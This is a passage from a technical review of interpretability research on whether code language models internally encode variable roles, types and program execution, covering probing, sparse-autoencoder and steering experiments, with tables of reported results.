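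In their main test, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it. Both variables came from the same language and had the same kind of declaration, and the researchers preferred pairs with names of similar length and similar numbers of surrounding loops and branches. They trained linear probes on four layers each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, then tested them on 4,238 new pairs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen variable with the role higher than one without it. Averaged over roles and layers, AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 for every model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

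Two baselines received only text. One used fragments of the variable's name, and the other used fragments of the code up to the point where the probe read the hidden state. The probes beat both baselines for every role and model, but not always by much. For most-wanted holders, the probes had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the code baseline. Words such as `max`, and a comparison followed by an assignment, are strong clues to this role.

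Most of what the probes use is not the variable's own name. Vasson and colleagues took 100 pairs for each role and replaced both variables' names with neutral ones. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. On the same pairs, the name baseline fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing, and the code baseline fell from 0.740 to 0.723. However, the test left the other names and the comments in place, and it removed hints without adding false ones, such as the name `largest` for a sum.

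### Edits that change the role

A probe could do well on these pairs by recognising the kind of code that usually surrounds an accumulator. To test whether it responds to the accumulation itself, Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role. For example, changing `total += result` to `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder and leaves almost everything else unchanged. After language models reviewed the edits, 1,698 pairs remained.

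The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs, depending on the model. The name baseline scored exactly 50%, because the name hadn't changed. The code baseline reached 75%, presumably because an edit from `+=` to `=` is visible in the text. The hidden states therefore add about 6 to 13 points over the code baseline.

The same probes nevertheless classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as still having the old role. The reason is that ranking two versions requires only that the original score higher, while classification requires the two scores to fall on opposite sides of a threshold. These invented scores for the gatherer role show how the results can differ:

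| Variable | Probe's score | With a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| `total`, with `total += result` | 0.90 | gatherer, correct |
| `total`, with `total = result` | 0.70 | gatherer, wrong |
| a list in another program | 0.20 | not a gatherer, correct |

Vasson and colleagues set the thresholds using pairs like the first and third rows. The edit lowers the score, but not below the threshold, because the program still starts `total` at zero, loops and uses the result at the end. A higher threshold would reject more edited variables, but it would also miss real gatherers in less typical code.

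The probes respond to the update that defines a variable's role, but they rely heavily on the code that usually surrounds it. This may be partly because their training data contained no edited programs. A probe trained on pairs of original and edited programs could find a direction in the hidden states that depends more on the update itself.

The place where the probe reads the hidden state had an even larger effect. All five models are decoders, so at the first `total` in `total = total + v`, the model hasn't yet processed the expression that makes it a gatherer. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted a new use of the variable, such as `print(total)`, after the statement and read the hidden state there. They compared three positions, training a separate probe for each at one layer per model:

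| Where the probe reads | Original ranked above edit |
|---|---|
| The variable's own token in the statement | 49.5–59.4% |
| The end of the statement | 79.0–91.5% |
| The inserted use of the variable | 85.6–92.0% |

A study that read only the variable's own token would have found almost no sensitivity to the edits and might have concluded that the models don't encode roles. The inserted line changes the program, but the good results at the end of the statement show that the models encode most of the information without it.

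Results also differed between languages, which the averages don't show. For steppers, AUROC was 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript, even though the probe's training data covered both. Python loops often mark a stepper with the word `range`, which may partly explain the gap.

### Single features and attempts at steering

Vasson and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split each hidden state into a few features and are trained to rebuild it from them. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one understandable concept.

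| Input to the probe | AUROC on matched pairs | Original ranked above edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81.3–87.7% |
| Hidden state rebuilt by the SAE | 0.857–0.881 | 73.9–78.4% |
| 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 72.2–75.3% |
| One feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62.2–71.3% |

No single feature did as well as the full hidden state. The role information seems to be spread over several features, and the SAEs lost some of what separates an original from its edited version. The best feature for a role often tracked something broader than the role. In Gemma 3 4B, the best feature for one-way flags has the public description "boolean data types". Its AUROC was 0.949 on matched pairs but only 0.354 on the edited programs, so it usually scored the edited variables higher than the originals. It apparently detected Boolean values, which are not unique to one-way flags.

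Vasson and colleagues also tried prompting, which was less accurate than probing. They gave twelve pretrained models a role's definition, the surrounding code and up to eight worked examples, and asked whether a variable had the role. Gemma 3 27B did best, with 72.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Its average precision was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the probes on smaller models. The two methods were not tested on the same cases, and the probes had thousands of examples to learn how the rules assign labels. Still, the gap suggests that these models encode more about roles than prompting reveals.

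To find out whether this information affects the code that a model writes, Vasson and colleagues steered three Gemma models on short Python problems. They either added a role's feature direction at every generated token or removed that direction from the model's weights. Removal often made the role disappear from the solution, but it usually left a program that failed its tests:

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed | Tests had also passed before |
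|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 13 |

A broken program often has no accumulator because it does very little, so a role's disappearance is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the chosen features with random ones is fairer. Role changes in programs that passed their tests were 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more common with the chosen features when a direction was removed, and 0.9 to 1.9 points more common when one was added. All six confidence intervals included zero. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated that role from every eligible program, but so did removing at least one of the random features.

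Adding a direction had some narrower effects. Among programs that still parsed, the stepper feature made `range` calls more common by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9 in Gemma 3 4B. The models used familiar syntax more often, but this falls short of control over what a variable does.

These results don't rule out that the models use role information. Before steering, Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 problems, so there were few working programs in which a role could change cleanly. Applying one direction at every token is also cruder than patching a particular variable at a particular line.

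Vasson and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by choosing the steering strength on a separate set of problems and allowing almost no loss of correctness. In 10 of 11 combinations of model and role, the best permitted strength was zero. In the other combination, the probe's direction, the SAE feature and a random direction in the hidden state each produced the intended role in one working program out of five.

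## Do models encode types?

Types test whether a model infers a property of variables that the code often leaves unstated. `sum_list` declares no types, but its operations imply them. For example, `v` must be a number because line 4 adds it to `total`. Much Python code also leaves types undeclared. Asare and Nadi (2026), in *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?*, examined 11,021 libraries and found that 83% declare at least one type, but the median library among those declares types for only about 20% of its functions.

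The evidence for a variable's type can be next to the variable, like the `0` in `total = 0`, or many lines away. Wu and colleagues think CodeSSM is worse than RoCoder at type inference because the task needs both short-range and long-range links. Training CodeSSM for the task shifted its early layers towards short-range links, and a redesign that countered the shift raised its F1 by up to 2 points.

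Names also suggest types, so a model can guess many types without following what the code does. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on such hints. It asked 64 models for the input and output types of 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language whose compiler infers types by formal rules. A second version of the test replaced the meaningful names with placeholders such as `f1` and `T1`. The best model on that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 55.9%, down from 90.4% with the original names.

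The loss of variable names doesn't account for all of that drop. The placeholders also replaced type names such as `Int` and `Bool`, and the models had probably memorised some of these well-known functions. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered helped most when the names were gone, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 30% to 51%, compared with 78% to 84% when the names were present. The model could evidently derive some types from the operations when it worked step by step, whereas a probe tests what a model has computed before it writes anything.

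### A call with the function's name missing

Gorgone and Carcassi avoided hints from names by randomising every name and value. They generated the same programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, 90,000 examples of each. The programs range from one-line functions to conditionals and loops. A simple untyped example looks like this, with `___` for the missing part of the function's name:

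```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 412
y = f____(n)
```

Only `f_a` works, because `n` is an integer and `len` needs something with a length. A Java version declares the types:

```java
static int f_a(int x) { return x + 1; }
static int f_b(String s) { return s.length(); }

int n = 412;
int y = f____(n);
```

In the input, `(n)` comes before the point where the model fills the gap, so even a decoder has processed the argument before filling it. Gorgone and Carcassi trained separate linear probes at every layer of Code Llama and SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, 24 layers) to predict the argument's type, the result's type, and which of the two functions fits.

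The table gives selectivity for probes trained and tested on the same kind of code, with the best layer in brackets. With the control at chance, the maximum is 87.5 for the eight types and 50 for the choice between two functions:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Java | Annotated Python | Untyped Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's type | Code Llama | 87 (16) | 86 (16) | 84 (16) |
| | SantaCoder | 87 (13) | 86 (11) | 85 (11) |
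| Result's type | Code Llama | 91 (14) | 83 (17) | 44 (18) |
| | SantaCoder | 83 (12) | 79 (12) | 40 (12) |
| Which function fits | Code Llama | 50 (16) | 47 (17) | 12 (13) |
| | SantaCoder | 47 (13) | 43 (13) | 4 (12) |

(Code Llama's 91 is above the maximum, so either its control probe scored below chance or the figure is a slip.)

Both models encode the argument's type almost as clearly in untyped Python as in Java. This is less impressive if the program sets the argument to a literal value, as in the example, because digits, quotation marks or square brackets show the type even when the values are randomised. The model has to use data flow to link the `n` in the call to the type of value assigned to it, but it doesn't have to infer the type from operations.

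To choose the function, the model does have to infer from `x + 1` and `len(xs)` what each function accepts. Without annotations, the probes' accuracy is only about 62% for Code Llama and 54% for SantaCoder, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe can read the choice almost perfectly in Java, so the low accuracy isn't due to the probe being linear. The Code Llama probe trained on untyped Python even reached about 79% on Java, compared with 62% on untyped Python. This probe had found a useful direction, but the hidden states for untyped code contain less information about which function fits.

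The result's type looks like a middle case, but those scores may involve no choice of function at all. Suppose a probe can read the return types of both functions and picks one at random. It is right half the time, plus whenever it picks the wrong function but the two types happen to match. If the two return types are independent and all eight are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{8} = 56.25\%$$

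Code Llama's selectivity of 44 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56.5%, and SantaCoder's selectivity of 40 corresponds to about 52.5%. Gorgone and Carcassi meant this task to test whether the hidden states contain the outcome of applying a function to an argument of a given type. In untyped Python, a probe could score at least as well just by knowing the two candidates. In Java and annotated Python, the line with the call declares the type of `y`, so a probe can also score well without any function application.

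In untyped code, then, the argument's type is available in the hidden states, but the models mostly don't seem to infer from it which function to choose. They may encode the type without using it, or they may not have inferred which types `f_a` and `f_b` accept, leaving nothing to match the argument against. A probe for the parameters' types would help to separate these explanations. It would also help to measure how often the models fill the gap correctly, since a model that usually picks the right function must encode the choice in some form that the probe missed.

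Mistakes in generated code give weak support to the first explanation. Gorgone and Carcassi cite a finding that nearly 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript are type errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that more than halved compilation errors by enforcing type rules from outside the model during generation. A model that reliably used types would gain little from this. However, some of the errors may occur where the model hadn't inferred the type.

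### From Java to Python and back

If a model encodes types in the same way for every language, a probe trained on Java should also work on Python. Gorgone and Carcassi tested this without any retraining:

| Trained on → tested on | Argument, Code Llama | Argument, SantaCoder | Result, Code Llama | Result, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → annotated Python | 77 | 68 | 45 | 70 |
| Java → untyped Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
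| Annotated Python → Java | 61 | 48 | 84 | 77 |
| Annotated → untyped Python | 82 | 73 | 20 | 17 |
| Untyped Python → Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Untyped → annotated Python | 83 | 86 | 74 | 54 |

The probes for the argument's type transferred fairly well in every direction. Gorgone and Carcassi consider the transfer from untyped Python to Java the most informative, because a probe trained on code without annotations can't have learned to rely on them. Some of this transfer is probably easy, since integers and strings look the same in both languages, but a Python list such as `["a", "b"]` becomes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java. On untyped Python, the probes were often better at identifying a value as a list than at identifying what the list contained. Code Llama's probes also predicted "integer" too often when transferred between languages.

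Probes for the result's type transfer badly in one direction, from typed code to untyped Python. Code Llama's probe trained on Java scores only 4 on untyped Python, an accuracy of about 16.5% against 12.5% for guessing. The declaration of `y` may explain this, because in Java the probe can learn to use the type written just before the call, which untyped Python lacks. Similarly, the probes trained on annotated Python score 84 and 77 on Java but only 20 and 17 on untyped Python. The evidence for a type representation shared across languages is therefore much stronger for arguments than for results.

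### Names that contradict the type

Gorgone and Carcassi then put misleading names into the programs. An integer called `n` might become `var_str`, and function names contradicted the functions' return types. They tested the existing probes on these programs at the same layers as before. Selectivity for the argument's type fell in all three sets:

| | Code Llama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 87 → 74 | 87 → 71 |
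| Annotated Python | 86 → 64 | 86 → 70 |
| Untyped Python | 84 → 61 | 85 → 76 |

Every name in this test spells out a false type, so a probe that always followed the name would never be right. On untyped Python, Code Llama's probe is still right about 73.5% of the time and SantaCoder's about 88.5%. The names therefore lower accuracy but usually don't determine the probe's answer. Type annotations give little protection, since Code Llama's accuracy falls almost as much on annotated Python as on untyped Python, and SantaCoder's falls more. Most bad names in real code are less misleading because they don't spell out a false type.

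Misleading names seem to make probes confuse similar types more than they make them predict the type named. Gorgone and Carcassi chose each name's false type at random from the seven wrong ones, so a probe that simply read the name would spread its errors evenly. Instead, SantaCoder's probe increasingly mistook integers for floats, Code Llama's mistook floats for integers, and both confused one kind of list with another. Results for strings stayed fairly stable.

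The probes were trained only on random names, so the lower scores don't prove that the type information is gone. Misleading names may have shifted the hidden states in a way that these probes can't handle, and a probe trained on such names might recover some of the loss. In code with declared types, the probes' scores are fairly stable through the late layers when names are random, but they drop there when names are misleading. A name may therefore have more influence close to the output than the best layer's scores suggest.

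Probe scores fall most when a probe is trained on one language and tested on another. Code Llama's argument probe falls from 77 to 36 when it is trained on Java and tested on annotated Python. Probes could barely recover the choice of function in untyped Python even without a change of language, and with one their scores fall to 4 for Code Llama and 1 for SantaCoder.

All of these results concern four basic types and lists of them. Gorgone and Carcassi leave richer relations between types, such as one type being a subtype (a special case) of another, to later work. They also leave open whether the directions they found with probes affect the code a model writes.

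### Attention heads that carry a declared type

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, intervened inside the models, although they measured the effect with probes. They examined Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B on generated Python, Java and Go code with declared types. In each model they found attention heads whose largest attention weight was from a variable's name to its declared type, in every example and in all three languages.

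North and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on these heads' outputs to find out what the heads pass on. The probes identified the variable's type perfectly. Probes on the residual stream just after the heads had accuracies between 72% and 100% when the training and test languages differed.

This is simpler than inferring a type, because the heads only have to copy a written label from one token to another. Some labels, such as `int`, are also the same in all three languages, which makes transfer easier. The heads add a mechanism to Gorgone and Carcassi's results, because the same part of the model copies the label in each language even though declaration syntax differs.

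North and colleagues then set the outputs of these heads to zero and tested the residual-stream probes again. Every probe had scored 100% on its own training language beforehand. Afterwards, the accuracies were:

| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

Python lost a great deal in every model, while Java lost little. North and colleagues raise the possibility that models translate other languages into an internal form of Python, but they say this needs more investigation. A simpler possible explanation for Java is that it puts the type directly before the name, as in `int x`, so a head that attends to the previous token could also supply the type. That wouldn't explain why two of the models did well on Go, which puts the type after the name.

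The experiment didn't switch off random heads for comparison, and zeroing a head can push a model into states that the probes weren't trained on. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models wrote worse code. *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs* (2024) does report an effect on output. Vectors computed from Python code corrected wrong type predictions in TypeScript, and vice versa.

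The two probing studies cover five models, all from 2023 or earlier and none with more than about 7 billion parameters. Evidence on newer models is fragmentary. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* describes a "boolean data types" feature in Gemma 3 4B that responds to `ret = False` but also to an English sentence about "a boolean", so the feature seems to track the topic as well as the type of any particular variable.

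## Do models encode what a program does when it runs?

What a program does when it runs depends on its input. If `sum_list` receives `[2, 5]`, the value of `total` is 0, then 2, then 7. These values aren't in the program's text, so a model must compute them to represent them. In a tiny artificial language, probes can recover similar information from a model's hidden states, though simpler explanations account for part of the probes' score. Studies of ordinary software have examined a much coarser property, whether the code passes its tests.

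### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a 350-million-parameter decoder from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version has five operations (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops or branches, so each operation produces exactly one new state. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five random grids. The model learned to predict the next token of text that gave the five pairs of input and output grids, followed by the program. The text did not include the states between the input and output grids.

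Given new pairs of input and output grids, the fully trained model wrote a program that turned every input into its output 92.4% of the time. During the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` operations. Over the next quarter, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Accuracy then climbed to over 90% in the last quarter, while variety stayed about the same.

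To look for the missing states, Jin and Rinard ran each model-written program one operation at a time. Their probes received the model's hidden state, averaged over all layers, and predicted three facts about the robot: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. By the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a network with one hidden layer, and 82.3 for one with two.

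Probe scores were lowest in the third quarter of training and then rose along with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, that share explained 82% to 90% of the variation in probe scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period correlate strongly.

Probes could also predict the robot's state after operations that the model had not yet written. Two operations ahead, the best probe scored 77.3, compared with 75.6 for a baseline that takes the true current state and predicts no change. One operation ahead, the probe scored 79.2 and the baseline 83.9. The baseline is hard to beat because it starts from the true state, but the probe's lead of under two points at two operations ahead is weak evidence of planning.

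### Did the probe do the interpreting?

The hidden states might contain only the input grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's state from these. Hewitt and Liang's control task can't test this, because its random labels follow no rule that a probe could learn. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the operations mean. They kept the programs and hidden states, recomputed the robot's states under the new meaning, and trained new probes to predict them. If the hidden states contained only the grids and the list, a probe should learn the new meaning as easily as the real one.

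They tried two new meanings, "flip" and "adversarial". For a robot that starts out facing north with no obstacles nearby, the same three operations would have these effects:

| Operation | Real meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turns to face east | turns to face west | moves one step north |
| `move` | moves one step east | moves one step west | turns to face west |
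| `putMarker` | adds a marker | adds a marker | turns to face south |

The probes scored lower under both new meanings:

| Probe | Real meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents the real meaning. But the adversarial meaning is probably harder to learn anyway, because four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, so a probe has more turns to track. Flip is a fairer comparison because it only swaps left and right. Its gap is small, partly because a probe can convert between the real path and the flipped one, which are mirror images unless an obstacle gets in the way.

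The output grids could also explain the flip gap. They are part of the model's input and show where the robot ends up under the real meaning. If the hidden states carry this information, it would help a probe for the real meaning but mislead one for the flipped meaning. Jin and Rinard ran a version with blank output grids, in which they also supplied the program instead of letting the model write it. For the robot's state one operation earlier, the linear probe's lead over flip shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7, and the strongest probe's from 1.7 to 0.1. The probes still scored 60.5 and 82.5 on the real meaning.

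The hidden states contain enough information to work out where the robot is, but the evidence that the model has already worked this out rests on small margins. However, the model had never trained on blank outputs, so they may have disrupted its usual computation.

Memorization is a less likely explanation, because every training program had at least six operations and the training text therefore never included the result of a shorter one. The strongest probe still identified the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after one to five operations. Its accuracy on position fell from 93% after one operation to 75% after five, as expected if errors accumulate. Position is also easier to guess after fewer operations, because only `move` can change it.

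The model writes correct programs for new grids, which is the best evidence that it learned what the operations do. It is less clear whether it does this by tracking the robot step by step, since Jin and Rinard didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the program would change.

### Filling in a missing comparison

*Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (Ahmed, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on real Java functions without using probes. The researchers hid a comparison operator, such as `==` or `<`, and had the model fill it in. They then rewrote the function so that it behaved the same but might need a different operator. One rewrite swaps the two branches of an `if` statement, so `==` has to become `!=`. The other swaps the two sides of the comparison, so `a > b` becomes `b < a`.

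| Rewrite | Model | Original correct | Rewritten correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped branches | RoBERTa, trained on English | 48% | 29% | 2% |
| | CodeBERT | 85% | 64% | 59% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 88% | 68% | 65% |
| Swapped sides | RoBERTa | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| | CodeBERT | 93% | 88% | 87% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 95% | 92% | 91% |

Guessing operators by their frequency never got more than 38% right in 1,000 simulations. The rewritten code has almost the same tokens as the original but in a less familiar order, and several operators would be grammatical in the gap. Ahmed and colleagues therefore argue that the code models must choose by meaning. For swapped branches, renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on barely lowered how often GraphCodeBERT got both versions right, from 65.2% to 64.6%. Moving the condition into a separate Boolean variable lowered the rate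 to 52.5%.

The averages hide a large difference between operators. Swapping the sides of `a == b` gives `b == a`, so the hidden operator stays the same, and about 84% of the examples for that rewrite use `==` or `!=`. Pooling GraphCodeBERT's results by type of operator gives approximately:

| Hidden operator | Before swapping branches | After | Before swapping sides | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
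| `==` or `!=` | 96% | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` | 58% | 23% | 84% | 60% |

After the branches were swapped, `a < b` should have become `a >= b`, but GraphCodeBERT often chose `>` instead, which changes the program's behavior when the two values are equal. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model makes this mistake because `<=` and `>=` are rare in the original code.

Common coding patterns could explain much of the success with `==` and `!=`. One of the functions creates a new object if `ctx == null` and otherwise calls `ctx.enter()`. After the swap, the call comes first and the condition has to be `ctx != null`. A model can get this right without working out what happens when the function runs, if it has learned that code which creates an object tends to follow `== null` and code which uses one tends to follow `!= null`.

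In 55% of cases, a search of the training data found neither version of the exact condition. GraphCodeBERT still got both versions right in 53% of those cases. This rules out copying a whole condition, but the model could still be using a pattern that applies to many variable names.

Their last test measured how far each edit moved the single hidden-state vector that summarises a program. Swapping the branches and correcting the operator moved the vector less than swapping the branches alone, by an average of 28% in CodeBERT and 16% in GraphCodeBERT. The uncorrected program is closer to the original as text, yet its vector is further away, so Ahmed and colleagues infer that the vectors reflect meaning. But the uncorrected program is often implausible. In the example above, it would call `ctx.enter()` only when `ctx` is null. Its vector may have moved further for that reason. A fairer comparison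 would use a program that does something different but equally sensible.

### When the answer appears and when the model can use it

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for the result of running a program inside ordinary pretrained models. They generated 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. Here is a simple program in the same style, which returns 4:

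```python
def advance(x, y, times):
    for _ in range(times):
        x, y = y, x + 2
    return x

answer = advance(1, 2, 3)
# The value of answer is "
```

The model has to give the digit as its next token, without writing out any steps. At each layer, Chen and colleagues tested the hidden state at the end of the prompt in two ways. They used a linear probe to test whether the answer is decodable, which they call availability. To test what they call readiness, they copied the hidden state into a prompt containing only the last line, with the program removed, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. They subtracted the scores that this short prompt produces alone, because it strongly favours the digit 1. An answer counts as ready at the first layer where both tests give the right digit.

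In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could find the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the rest of the model could express it. Across 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this gap took up 24% to 42% of the layers.

Reaching readiness did not guarantee a correct output. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the first three columns of numbers give percentages of the programs whose answer a probe could decode at some layer. The last column gives the share of ready answers that the model later lost:

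| Task | Ready and kept | Ready but lost | Never ready | Ready answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 70.8 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 16% |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 18.1 | 28% |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 47% |
| The same loop written out line by line | 28.0 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 49% |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 43.4 | 51% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 26.2 | 35.6 | 38.2 | 58% |

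In some of these losses, the model may never have encoded the right answer. With only ten digits and 28 layers, both tests can briefly agree on the right digit by chance. When Chen and colleagues required three correct layers in a row, a quarter of the ready cases no longer qualified. Chance could also affect the first decodable layer, which came on average only 10% to 19% of the way through the models. Some digits were more common than others, so a probe could be right that early by guessing a frequent one.

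An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that many of the losses are real. They took the hidden state from the first ready layer and blended it back in two layers later, at 30% strength. This corrected 37% to 67% of the lost answers, depending on the task. But on the arithmetic programs, only 60% of the answers that had been right stayed right.

The readiness test also misses some answers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 17.7% of the cases that never became ready still ended with the right digit, compared with 10% for random guessing. Removing the program prevents the later layers from going back to it, which they can do in normal use.

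The model failed in different ways depending on what made a program harder. Going from two arithmetic steps to four reduced the share of kept answers from 42.6% to 12.6%, mainly because the model lost more answers that had been ready. Going from one function call to three nested calls reduced the share from 61.1% to 2.5%, mainly because fewer answers became ready.

The two loop tasks compare programs that perform the same updates, either in a loop or written out. Answers became decodable at similar depths in both, but fewer became ready when the updates were written out. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues studied pairs of programs that update two variables, as in the example. They copied the output of the feed-forward network in layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score, but fixed only 13 of 70 wrong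 answers. Copying layer 26 alone closed 59.8% of the gap, and copying it from an unrelated program closed 29.5%, so about half of the single-layer effect doesn't depend on the matching loop. The two-layer experiment didn't include a copy from an unrelated program.

### From short programs to ordinary code

Jin and Rinard trained their model on text that included the result of running each program. Most public code doesn't come with inputs and outputs, so their experiment shows that predicting text can teach a model what operations do, but it is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining does so.

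Chen and colleagues tested models with ordinary pretraining, and their results suggest that a single pass through the layers is a poor way to run even a short program. A 7-billion-parameter model that fails at four arithmetic steps most of the time is unlikely to track every value through a long function. Larger models in the study kept more answers, but still lost many. The tests don't cover models that write out their reasoning, which can store intermediate values in the text.

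None of these studies recovers a variable's value at a particular line of ordinary software. Researchers have instead asked whether hidden states distinguish correct code from incorrect code. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess et al., 2025) pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same task and takes the difference between their hidden states at the last token. It then finds the main direction along which these differences vary, and scores a new solution by the dot product of that solution's hidden state with this direction.

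They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on picking the one correct solution out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, accuracy was 50% to 56% using the direction, compared with at most 41% using the models' stated confidence. On the simpler HumanEval tasks, accuracy using the direction was 41% to 61%, and the best alternative again reached 41%. Random guessing scored about 28% on BigCodeBench and 31% on HumanEval.

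Picking the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability scored only 5% to 6% on BigCodeBench, far below chance. This points to a problem with the test. The correct solution always came from the benchmark, while the wrong ones came from language models, and a model may assign higher probability to code written in the style of other models. The direction could therefore partly separate benchmark code from model-written code. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) raises the related concern that such pairs may also differ in variable names or style.

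When one language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect examples used to find the direction, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 63% on HumanEval, slightly better than before, but 12% on BigCodeBench. Each of these directions came from only about five tasks, so some instability is unsurprising.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ranked several solutions sampled from the same model, so the solutions did not differ in source. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked solution solved a relative 21.3% more tasks than using the model's direct answer, compared with 17.7% more for an existing trained ranker. On BigCodeBench, the gain was 51.1%, but picking a sample at random already gained 32.5%. The hidden states seem to carry some information about correctness, though less than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

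### Coding agents in real repositories

A coding agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, at 1,231 tasks from real software projects. They re-evaluated the project after every edit and trained linear probes to predict the outcome from the models' hidden states. They never divided attempts at the same task between the training and test data.

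The best probes predicted whether the current code passes all its tests with an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna. They predicted about as well whether fewer tests fail than at the start. When Silva and colleagues applied the probes for test results to the other set of tasks without retraining, AUROC fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. On the mostly Python benchmark, where over 92% of versions parsed, probes could barely predict whether a given version would parse.

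These results are the most realistic, but they are also the weakest evidence that a model works out what code does. An agent often runs the tests and reads the results, so its hidden states may only reflect a message that the tests passed. They may also reflect how easy the task is. Silva and colleagues cite a study by Di Cicco (2026) in which a probe predicted correctness before the model had written any code, so that signal can't have come from analysing the finished program. Retraining the probes on shuffled labels reduced their scores to chance, but this doesn't show which cue the probes used.

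The same problem affects the paper's claim that agents anticipate the results of edits about 25 steps before making them. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether all tests would pass fell as the probe predicted further ahead. Over 25 steps, it dropped from about 0.77 to 0.55 on one benchmark and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. A probe that detected easy tasks would produce a plateau like this.

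The results also change rarely. The median attempt had 52 steps but only two edits, and each result holds until the next edit, so the future result is often the same as the current one. Comparing the probes with Jin and Rinard's baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, would show how much the probes add. Silva and colleagues say that their probes don't show whether the agents use this information, and they leave steering experiments to later work. A stricter probing experiment would use only edits that change the result and read the hidden states before the agent runs the tests.

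## How much do edits that leave behaviour unchanged alter a model's output?

Edits that preserve a program's behaviour change code models' answers, but by very different amounts. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), renaming the variables in short Python functions lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting the functions' output by more than 23 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by less than one. Results also vary because researchers try different edits and count failures differently.

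### Average drop, worst case and attack success rate

Suppose a model answers a question about five programs, then about three edited versions of each. These results are invented:

| Program | Original | Variable renamed | Loop rewritten | Unused code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong |
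| 5 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The average drop compares accuracy before and after the edits. The three edited columns average 73.3%, so the drop is 6.7 points.

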